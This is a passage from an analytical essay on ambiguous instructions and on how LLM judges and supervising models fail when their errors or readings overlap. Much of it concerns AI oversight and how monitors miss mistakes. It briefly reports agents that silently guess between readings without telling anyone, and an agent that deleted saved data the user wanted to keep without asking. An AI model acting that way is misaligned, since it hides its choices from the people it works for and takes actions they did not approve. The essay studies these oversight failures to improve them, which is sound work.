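Suppose that, after careful thought, 100 raters would all accept both yes and no for the email that says 6 March. But 60 of them overlook the later Friday and say yes, and the other 40 split evenly, which gives 80 yeses and 20 noes. The split would be the same if 80 raters were certain that the user meant 6 March and 20 were certain that the user meant 13 March. We can't infer what raters think from their forced answers unless we know how often they overlook a reading and how they choose when they notice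 both.

Adding "maybe" as a third option to a yes-or-no question works as well as a response set, as long as raters must choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. If "maybe" just means "I'm not sure", it groups people who see two good readings with people who can't understand the email.

The 31% includes harm from causes other than ambiguity. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* points out that more than one rating can also be reasonable because the instructions rely on a vague concept such as "stereotype". Many disputes about toxicity come from vague concepts like this, or from differences between cultures in what people find acceptable. Response sets help with these disputes too, but a developer can't tell from them which kind of problem caused a split.

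### Open questions and firm verdicts

A model that treats a question as open when answering it may still take a side when judging arguments about it. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* with questions people disagree about, from moral dilemmas to unsolved scientific problems. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. When answering, a model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. When judging, it compared two short arguments, one for each side, that another copy of the same model had written, and could pick a winner or declare a tie.

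Every model was neutral less often when it compared arguments than when it answered the questions itself. The researchers conclude that a model that gives balanced answers will not necessarily be a balanced judge. That is a useful warning for developers, but the two tasks are not equivalent, because a judge at a school debate may think a question is open and still find that one side argued better. The researchers observed that the models' judgments did depend more on reasoning and presentation than on the position an argument took.

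Other results suggest that the quality of the arguments wasn't the whole explanation. In another setup, two models debated for three rounds before a third judged them. How often the judge declared a tie depended mainly on which model was judging, and little on which models had debated. Judges therefore seem to have their own thresholds for declaring a tie, as models do for calling a sentence ambiguous. The prompt's wording also mattered. In an early trial, GPT-4o usually took a side unless explicitly offered a neutral answer.

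The category the researchers call linguistic inference ambiguity seems closest to ambiguous language. Each item gave the beginning and end of a story and asked which of two events better explained the ending. In one, a man buys a rooster and later finds that roosters crow whenever they feel like it. The two possible events were that the rooster never crowed and that the man built it a house in the backyard. A hundred people had answered each item, and the researchers kept only the items on which no more than 70% had chosen the same event.

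On these items, all five models became more neutral when they scored the two arguments separately from 0 to 10, with equal scores counting as neutral. This is weak evidence that the judges noticed an ambiguity, although it looks like an exception to the general pattern. They often gave equal scores because both arguments were well written. The rooster story also doesn't have two meanings, since people understand every sentence in the same way and disagree about what probably happened in between.

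### Can models predict disagreement?

Even when a model judge picks a winner, the spread of its scores might indicate that people would disagree. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of judges' scores with the spread of people's on 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots. For GPT-4o, the correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the method. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was between 0.14 and 0.24 when the model scored replies, and about zero when it only ranked them.

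The correlations might be higher with better data on human disagreement. The dataset's totals imply an average of only about 2.6 human judgements per comparison, which is too few to measure disagreement well. In HelpSteer2, where people rated five qualities separately, GPT-4o's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement about correctness (0.36) and helpfulness (0.24), but hardly at all with disagreement about complexity or verbosity.

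Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the request. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges often gave different scores when they rated the same text again, and in the worst cases the scores were almost arbitrary. A developer who took every unstable score as a sign of ambiguity would therefore flag many clear requests as ambiguous.

Asking directly how other people would answer seems to work better. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of people would say yes to questions such as whether a post was hateful. A share close to half means the model expects a lot of disagreement. They compared this with asking a model ten times for the most likely answer and counting the yeses. The direct question better indicated which texts would divide people in 95% of the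 comparisons. Law students also gave less biased answers when asked how other readers would understand a statute.

Reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which had trained on problems whose answers a program can check, with ordinary models built on the same base models. They used five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

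| Comparison, on the texts that divided people most | How often the first predicted the split better |
|---|---|
| Model trained to reason on checkable problems, against its ordinary counterpart | 18% |
| Ordinary model told to reason step by step, against the same model answering directly | 70% |

Making the reasoning models think longer didn't reliably help. The researchers suspect that training on problems with one right answer makes a model look for one right answer on other tasks too. Reasoning step by step may help an ordinary model by leading it to consider several opinions. That benefit would conflict somewhat with the finding that explanations narrow a judge's scores, but that finding came from judges rating replies, while the prompt here told models to consider how people might disagree.

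The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) calls the evidence on reasoning mixed. It cites new work by Chen and colleagues in which long reasoning mainly determined the final answer and did little to improve predictions of the distribution of people's answers. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), Kulmizev and colleagues found that the distribution of models' labels only partly matched human disagreement, and that the match varied by model.

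Comparing several models or prompts is another way to predict disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the 2026 study of political texts, agreement between 13 models and a researcher was about 0.89 when the other two researchers agreed and 0.66 when they didn't, on the tasks with the more reliable human labels. For most models, small prompt changes also altered the answers more on the texts that divided the researchers. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 825 remarks that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less often their majority vote matched the experts.

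Models from different companies disagreed with each other much more than models from the same company did, and telling a model to imitate individual experts produced little variation. Even models from different companies can all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a request is clear.

### Telling meaning from taste

Most of these methods predict that people will disagree, but not why. Asking judges about separate qualities gives some indication of the reason. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 model judges compared pairs of replies overall and on individual attributes, such as harmfulness and factual accuracy. On pairs selected because the judges disagreed, agreement was 49.8% on the overall winner and 84.3% on the attributes. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs, with 57.6% agreement on the overall winner and 92.8% on the attributes.

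If judges agree that one reply is more thorough and the other is shorter but prefer different replies, they are probably weighing thoroughness and brevity differently. This disagreement comes from taste or priorities, so a clearer request wouldn't remove it unless the user said how long the reply should be.

Some disagreements are more serious than the averages show. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed about harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but about the correctness of the final answer only 66.0% of the time. They may disagree about correctness because one made a mistake, or because they read the question differently and an answer that is correct under one reading is often wrong under the other.

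The problem may instead lie in the grading criteria. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual judges were reasonably self-consistent but disagreed substantially with each other, and suggests that some criteria may be underspecified. This pattern would appear if each judge consistently applied its own interpretation of "helpful", but also if some judges were consistently stricter than others.

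Rewording the request and collecting the ratings again would separate these explanations better. The AmbiEnt study did this with ambiguous sentences, and people then agreed much more. A developer could change the PostgreSQL request to "Respond to my commands as a PostgreSQL server would" and show the same two replies to the same people. If those who preferred the speech had only understood the request differently, they should switch to the command prompt. If they still prefer the speech, the disagreement was about something else. The same test would work on model judges, and on grading criteria too. Zhang and colleagues didn't use it to check their categories, so the share of disagreements they attribute to different interpretations rests on their own reading of each pair.

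## When a supervising model shares the misreading

If a supervising model reads an instruction differently from the model that did the work, it will probably object, and somebody may then discover that the instruction was ambiguous. If both models misread it in the same way, the supervisor approves the work. That approval may do more harm than having no supervisor, because it gives the principal a reason not to check the work.

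### Four steps to an unnoticed mistake

The worry about model supervision depends on four things happening in turn:

1. The working model adopts one reading of an ambiguous instruction and doesn't mention the other.
2. The supervising model adopts the same reading, so the work looks right to it.
3. The principal meant the other reading.
4. No later check reveals the mistake before it does harm.

If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the chances of each step given the steps before it, the share of ambiguities that end in unnoticed harm is

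*a* × *b* × *c* × *d*

If four independent steps each happen 80% of the time, all four happen together only 41% of the time, so the argument needs good evidence for every step.

### Working models that choose silently

Models rarely ask about ambiguous requests, and an agent that picks one reading without asking can ruin a whole piece of work. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) took 51 tasks in which an agent had to predict one column of a table, and made it unclear which column. In a task about bicycle sharing, for example, they renamed the target column from "count" to "val_1", added an equally plausible invented column called "val_2", and told the agent to "predict value". Five agents, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks and never mentioned that there were two candidates.

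Those error rates are about what guessing would produce. "Val_1" was right in 31 of the 51 tasks, so an agent that always chose it would be wrong 39% of the time. The agents' real failure was that they didn't tell anyone they had guessed.

The agents might have failed to ask because nobody had invited them to. When the researchers let them put one question to a model that had the answer, the agents recovered much of their lost performance. But no combination of model and instructions got them to ask only about the ambiguous tasks and not the clear ones.

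*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases of ambiguous instructions in which no model pointed out the ambiguity. Sometimes a model happened to choose the less dangerous reading, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". A supervisor that checks only the outcome would count such a run as a success. The evidence for this step is good, at least for models from the first half of 2026.

### Nine judges that count as two

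Most of the evidence that supervisors make the same mistakes as working models comes from studies of model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the first sentence entailed the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The phi coefficient between two judges' errors averaged 0.391.

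A textbook formula converts this correlation into a number of independent judges. Suppose each judge's errors have variance *s*² and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*. The average of *n* judges' errors then has variance

(*s*² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* independent judges' errors would have variance *s*²/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Kohli uses this formula unchanged, with the average phi coefficient as *r*, and credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges count as 2.18 independent judges. In another test, where the judges chose the better of two replies, the correlation was 0.44, so nine judges counted as 9 / 4.52, or 1.99. Adding judges hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.391, a thousand judges would count as fewer than 2.6.

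The formula describes how much an average varies, not how often a majority vote is right. Kohli tested majority votes separately on the sentence pairs. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual tendencies predicted that the majority would be right about 94% of the time.

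The results for unanimous verdicts matter most for supervision. All nine judges gave the same answer for 319 pairs, but most people disagreed with that answer on about 29 of them, or one in eleven. Some of these disagreements may reflect a different standard rather than a misreading, since the judges were too ready to answer "contradiction".

People also share errors, but apparently fewer of them. Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to 5.8 independent judges on the same sentences. That comparison favours people, because the answer key was their own most common answer.

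In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) ran a similar test with small open models and some newer leading ones, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. For each of 400 pairs of replies, the judges chose which was better.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Count as | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
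| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models made few mistakes, but tended to make them on the same pairs. Some of these may be errors in the answer key, which would make accurate judges look wrong together. The table also shows that the number of effective judges is a poor target in itself, since the mixed panel counted as nearly four judges but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models.

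### Judges that accept their own mistakes

Two judges that err together are not quite the same as a supervisor that approves a working model's error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the second situation more directly. Nine models marked other models' answers to exam-style questions without an answer key. The researchers measured how similar two models were by how often they chose the same answer, right or wrong, on a multiple-choice version:

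similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A judge has no basis for marking an answer wrong if it would have made the same mistake. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

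Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They note that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not show that similarity causes the higher marks.

### From shared errors to shared readings

None of these experiments tested whether a supervisor adopts the working model's reading of an ambiguous instruction. Software engineers have debated a version of this question since 1986, when Knight and Leveson had programmers write the same program independently. The programs often failed on the same inputs. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), one reason was that programmers interpreted ambiguous specifications in the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also says that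 programmers with similar training are likely to misread a specification in the same way, but reports that the shared faults in the 1986 experiment mostly involved particular geometric calculations. The experiment therefore shows that people working independently can make the same errors, but it is weaker evidence that they misread instructions in the same way.

Models don't always share a reading. Leading models acting as judges often gave different verdicts when applying OpenAI's rules, although models mostly gave the same answer to political texts that divided people.

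A supervisor also sees the finished work, which may suggest the reading it was based on. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with no outside specification can only check code against itself, not against what it was meant to do. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a model wrote tests after seeing faulty code, the tests often repeated the fault, so the code passed. Tests written independently of the code caught significantly more faults.

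The best objection to this step is that someone can tell a supervisor to look for second readings. GPT-4.1 recognised most ambiguous search questions when asked, but almost never raised the ambiguity while answering. With the right instructions, a model could therefore catch many ambiguities as a supervisor that it would miss as a worker. It is plausible that supervisors often share a misreading, but nobody has measured how often.

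### A hundred ambiguities

An invented example shows how much the overlap could matter. Suppose 100 instructions each contain an ambiguity with serious consequences, and the working model misses 80 of them. A supervisor that misses 40% of ambiguities, independently of the working model, would let 32 of those 80 through, while one that misses 80% of the cases the working model missed would let 64 through.

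Similarity explains only part of that difference. A supervisor that lets 64 ambiguities through must miss at least 64 of the 100, so it is also a poorer detector. If it missed exactly 64, and its misses were unrelated to the working model's, it would let about 51 through. Poorer detection would then account for 19 of the extra 32, and similarity for the other 13. If the supervisor missed 80, it could let 64 through even if its misses were unrelated to the working model's. A supervisor that misses only 40 cannot let more than 40 through, however similar it is to the working model.

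A developer choosing a supervising model should therefore measure how many of the working model's misses it catches. Neither overall accuracy nor correlation shows this.

An ambiguity that gets through leads to wrong work only when the working model guesses the principal's meaning incorrectly. If it guesses correctly three times out of four, the 32 cases produce 8 pieces of wrong work and the 64 cases produce 16.

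### What the principal meant

The three-in-four figure is invented, and there is no good estimate of the true one. In the tasks about the two columns, the researchers decided which column was right. In ordinary use, the most common reading of a phrase is common because people usually mean it, so a model that chooses it will often be right. This is probably the strongest objection to the argument. It applies less to principals whose dialect or profession gives a phrase an unusual meaning, because a model could repeatedly misread their instructions in the same way.

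*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that a supervising model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, approved an answer to the wrong question. The user had typed "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" and, according to the dataset, wanted to know who played the girl in the 2003 film. The supervised model answered a more obvious question about the two characters, and Gemini marked the answer correct even though it had the intended answer for comparison. This was the only error the researchers found in 30 verdicts. They thought the answer was hard to fault because it stated its interpretation, and noted that a real user could have noticed the mismatch and asked again.

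### Mistakes that pass later checks

Automatic checks often can't reveal a misreading. In the two-column experiment, the agents' programs ran and produced valid files whichever column they predicted, so a test of the file format couldn't show whether they had predicted the one the principal wanted.

People don't reliably catch such mistakes either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a less obvious requirement. People fixed 28 of these 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They could consult the written requirements throughout, so they had more help than a principal who never realised that an instruction had two meanings.

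In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers said they rarely watched agents work and mainly reviewed the results afterwards. They will still notice some misreadings, such as when a report arrives on the wrong Friday. Discovering a misreading late may also be acceptable if it causes only a day's delay. A misreading is most likely to go unnoticed when the result looks equally sensible on both readings, as a prediction of the wrong column does.

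### Who would have noticed?

Whether a supervisor helps depends on what the principal would have noticed alone.

| | Supervisor would notice | Supervisor would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal would notice** | The warning saves little, though it may come earlier than the principal's own discovery | The principal can correct the mistake, but only after looking at the work or learning which reading the model used |
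| **Principal would miss it** | The supervisor is most valuable, provided the principal takes the warning seriously | Nobody raises the ambiguity, and it comes to light through its consequences, if at all |

A model's ability to catch what people overlook may be just as important to oversight as what the model itself overlooks, though discussions of oversight tend to focus on the latter. Writers have trouble seeing a second meaning in their own words, and readers miss many ambiguities even when searching for them. A model can search every instruction, however tedious the task.

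In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured the same four combinations for a different ability. People and models judged 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The human answer and a Claude Sonnet model's answer were both right for about 50% of items and both wrong for 22%. Only the model was right for 15.5%, and only the people were right for 12.7%. If noticing ambiguity followed the same pattern, models would catch ambiguities that people miss slightly more often than people would catch ones that models miss. The pattern may not carry over, because these items had definite answers and the people judging them had not written the instructions.

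People also sometimes notice faults in instructions that models simply follow. In Hartmann's study of "they", people's apparently poor scores led to the discovery that the instructions were inconsistent.

No published study appears to have tested principals, working models and supervising models on the same ambiguous instructions. The closest is *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 real programming sessions in which a user eventually objected to a decision the agent had made without asking. Eight models acting as supervisors saw the record up to the objection and had to identify the decision that most needed the user's approval.

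The supervisors, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, cited a relevant part of the record in 34% to 55% of sessions. A program that reorganised the record by task raised this to between 37% and 61%. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest records to 42% in the longest. The supervisors might have done better with more time to reason, since the researchers had turned reasoning off or set it low. But they also had an advantage over real supervisors, because they knew that every session contained such a decision.

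These results cover only decisions that the user eventually noticed, so they can't show how often supervisors catch what principals overlook. Many of the decisions also had nothing to do with ambiguity. For example, one agent deleted saved data that the user wanted to keep.

### The cost of needless warnings

A supervisor told to search for ambiguity will raise many false alarms. Suppose it performs as GPT-4.1 did on search questions, and reviews 1,000 instructions of which 50 are ambiguous. It would flag about 38 of the ambiguous instructions and about 490 of the clear ones, or about 13 false alarms for every useful warning. A principal who has to read every warning will probably stop paying attention before reaching most of the useful ones.

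*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) shows the same problem in engineering. An agent turned written briefs into specifications for software that designs physical structures. Letting it ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. When it could ask only about details it had marked as assumptions, it asked no needless questions but lost three of the correct results.

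The agent's notes mentioned an assumption in five of the six wrong specifications, but also in 19 of the 41 right ones, so reading them would not have solved the problem. Whether 45 needless questions are too many depends on how much harm an error would do. An engineer might gladly spend an hour answering them to avoid six faulty bridges, but not if the errors would do little harm.

### Supervisors from different families

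A supervising model from another company can still make many of the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Having the models reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Pairing a strong model with a weak one reduces the overlap in errors more than pairing two strong ones, but the weak model also disagrees with many more correct judgements. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Suppose a leading model judges 1,000 pairs of replies and gets 80 wrong. By a rough calculation from their figures, another leading model would disagree with about 32 of the 80 errors and about 32 of the 920 correct judgements. A small model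 would disagree with about 44 of the errors and about 300 of the correct judgements.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 documents and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. Song also excluded one set of records because its origin was uncertain, and could not verify the other same-model records.

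*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) gives some further support for using a different model, since it found that the errors a model makes every time often differ from one model to another. Asking the same model to think differently seems less promising. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), prompts that encouraged contrarian reasoning did not reliably make a model's forecasting errors differ from people's.

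### Restating the task

To avoid being influenced by the finished work, a supervising model can describe what a correct result would look like before seeing that work, using only the instruction and its context. The description includes any second result the instruction could allow. Someone then compares it with what the working model did. The finding that independent tests catch more faults indirectly supports this method, since a test is a kind of restatement of the instruction. However, the comparison won't help detect a misreading that both models favour.

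The working model can also restate the task to the principal. If it writes "I took the deadline to be 6 March", the principal can catch the mistake even when neither model noticed the ambiguity, because the principal knows which date was intended. The restatement has to be concrete, because "I will send the report next Friday" repeats the ambiguity and the principal will approve it without seeing the mistake.

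Restating the task to the principal seems the most promising simple check, but it only works if the principal reads the restatement. It works best for ambiguities that a date, number or example can settle. A restated deadline takes a second to check, but a summary of a 40-page specification could contain many misreadings that a busy principal would miss.

### Referring doubts to a person

People's errors seem to overlap with a model's less than another model's errors do. In Shi and colleagues' study, the error correlation was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between the two models. The overlap grew when people had help from a model. People working alone were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, but only 20.6% when they saw three answers suggested by Sonnet. They were more accurate with this help on the items Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.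 The comparison wasn't designed to show cause and effect, but it suggests asking people what an instruction means before showing them a model's interpretation.

It also matters who receives the question, because a colleague may notice a second meaning but only the principal knows which was intended. Either may become less attentive after repeated approvals. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. These numbers are small, and seeing a failure made no difference overall, but an occasional specific warning may be more useful than asking a person to approve everything.

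Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that, before adopting a model, hospitals use their own cases to measure how much its errors overlap with their clinicians' errors. An organisation that uses agents could test possible supervising models in a similar way, using instructions that have caused misunderstandings. It could remove the later correspondence, give each instruction to several possible supervisors, and count how many of the working model's misreadings each one catches. Adding similar instructions that everyone understood would show how many needless warnings each supervisor gives.
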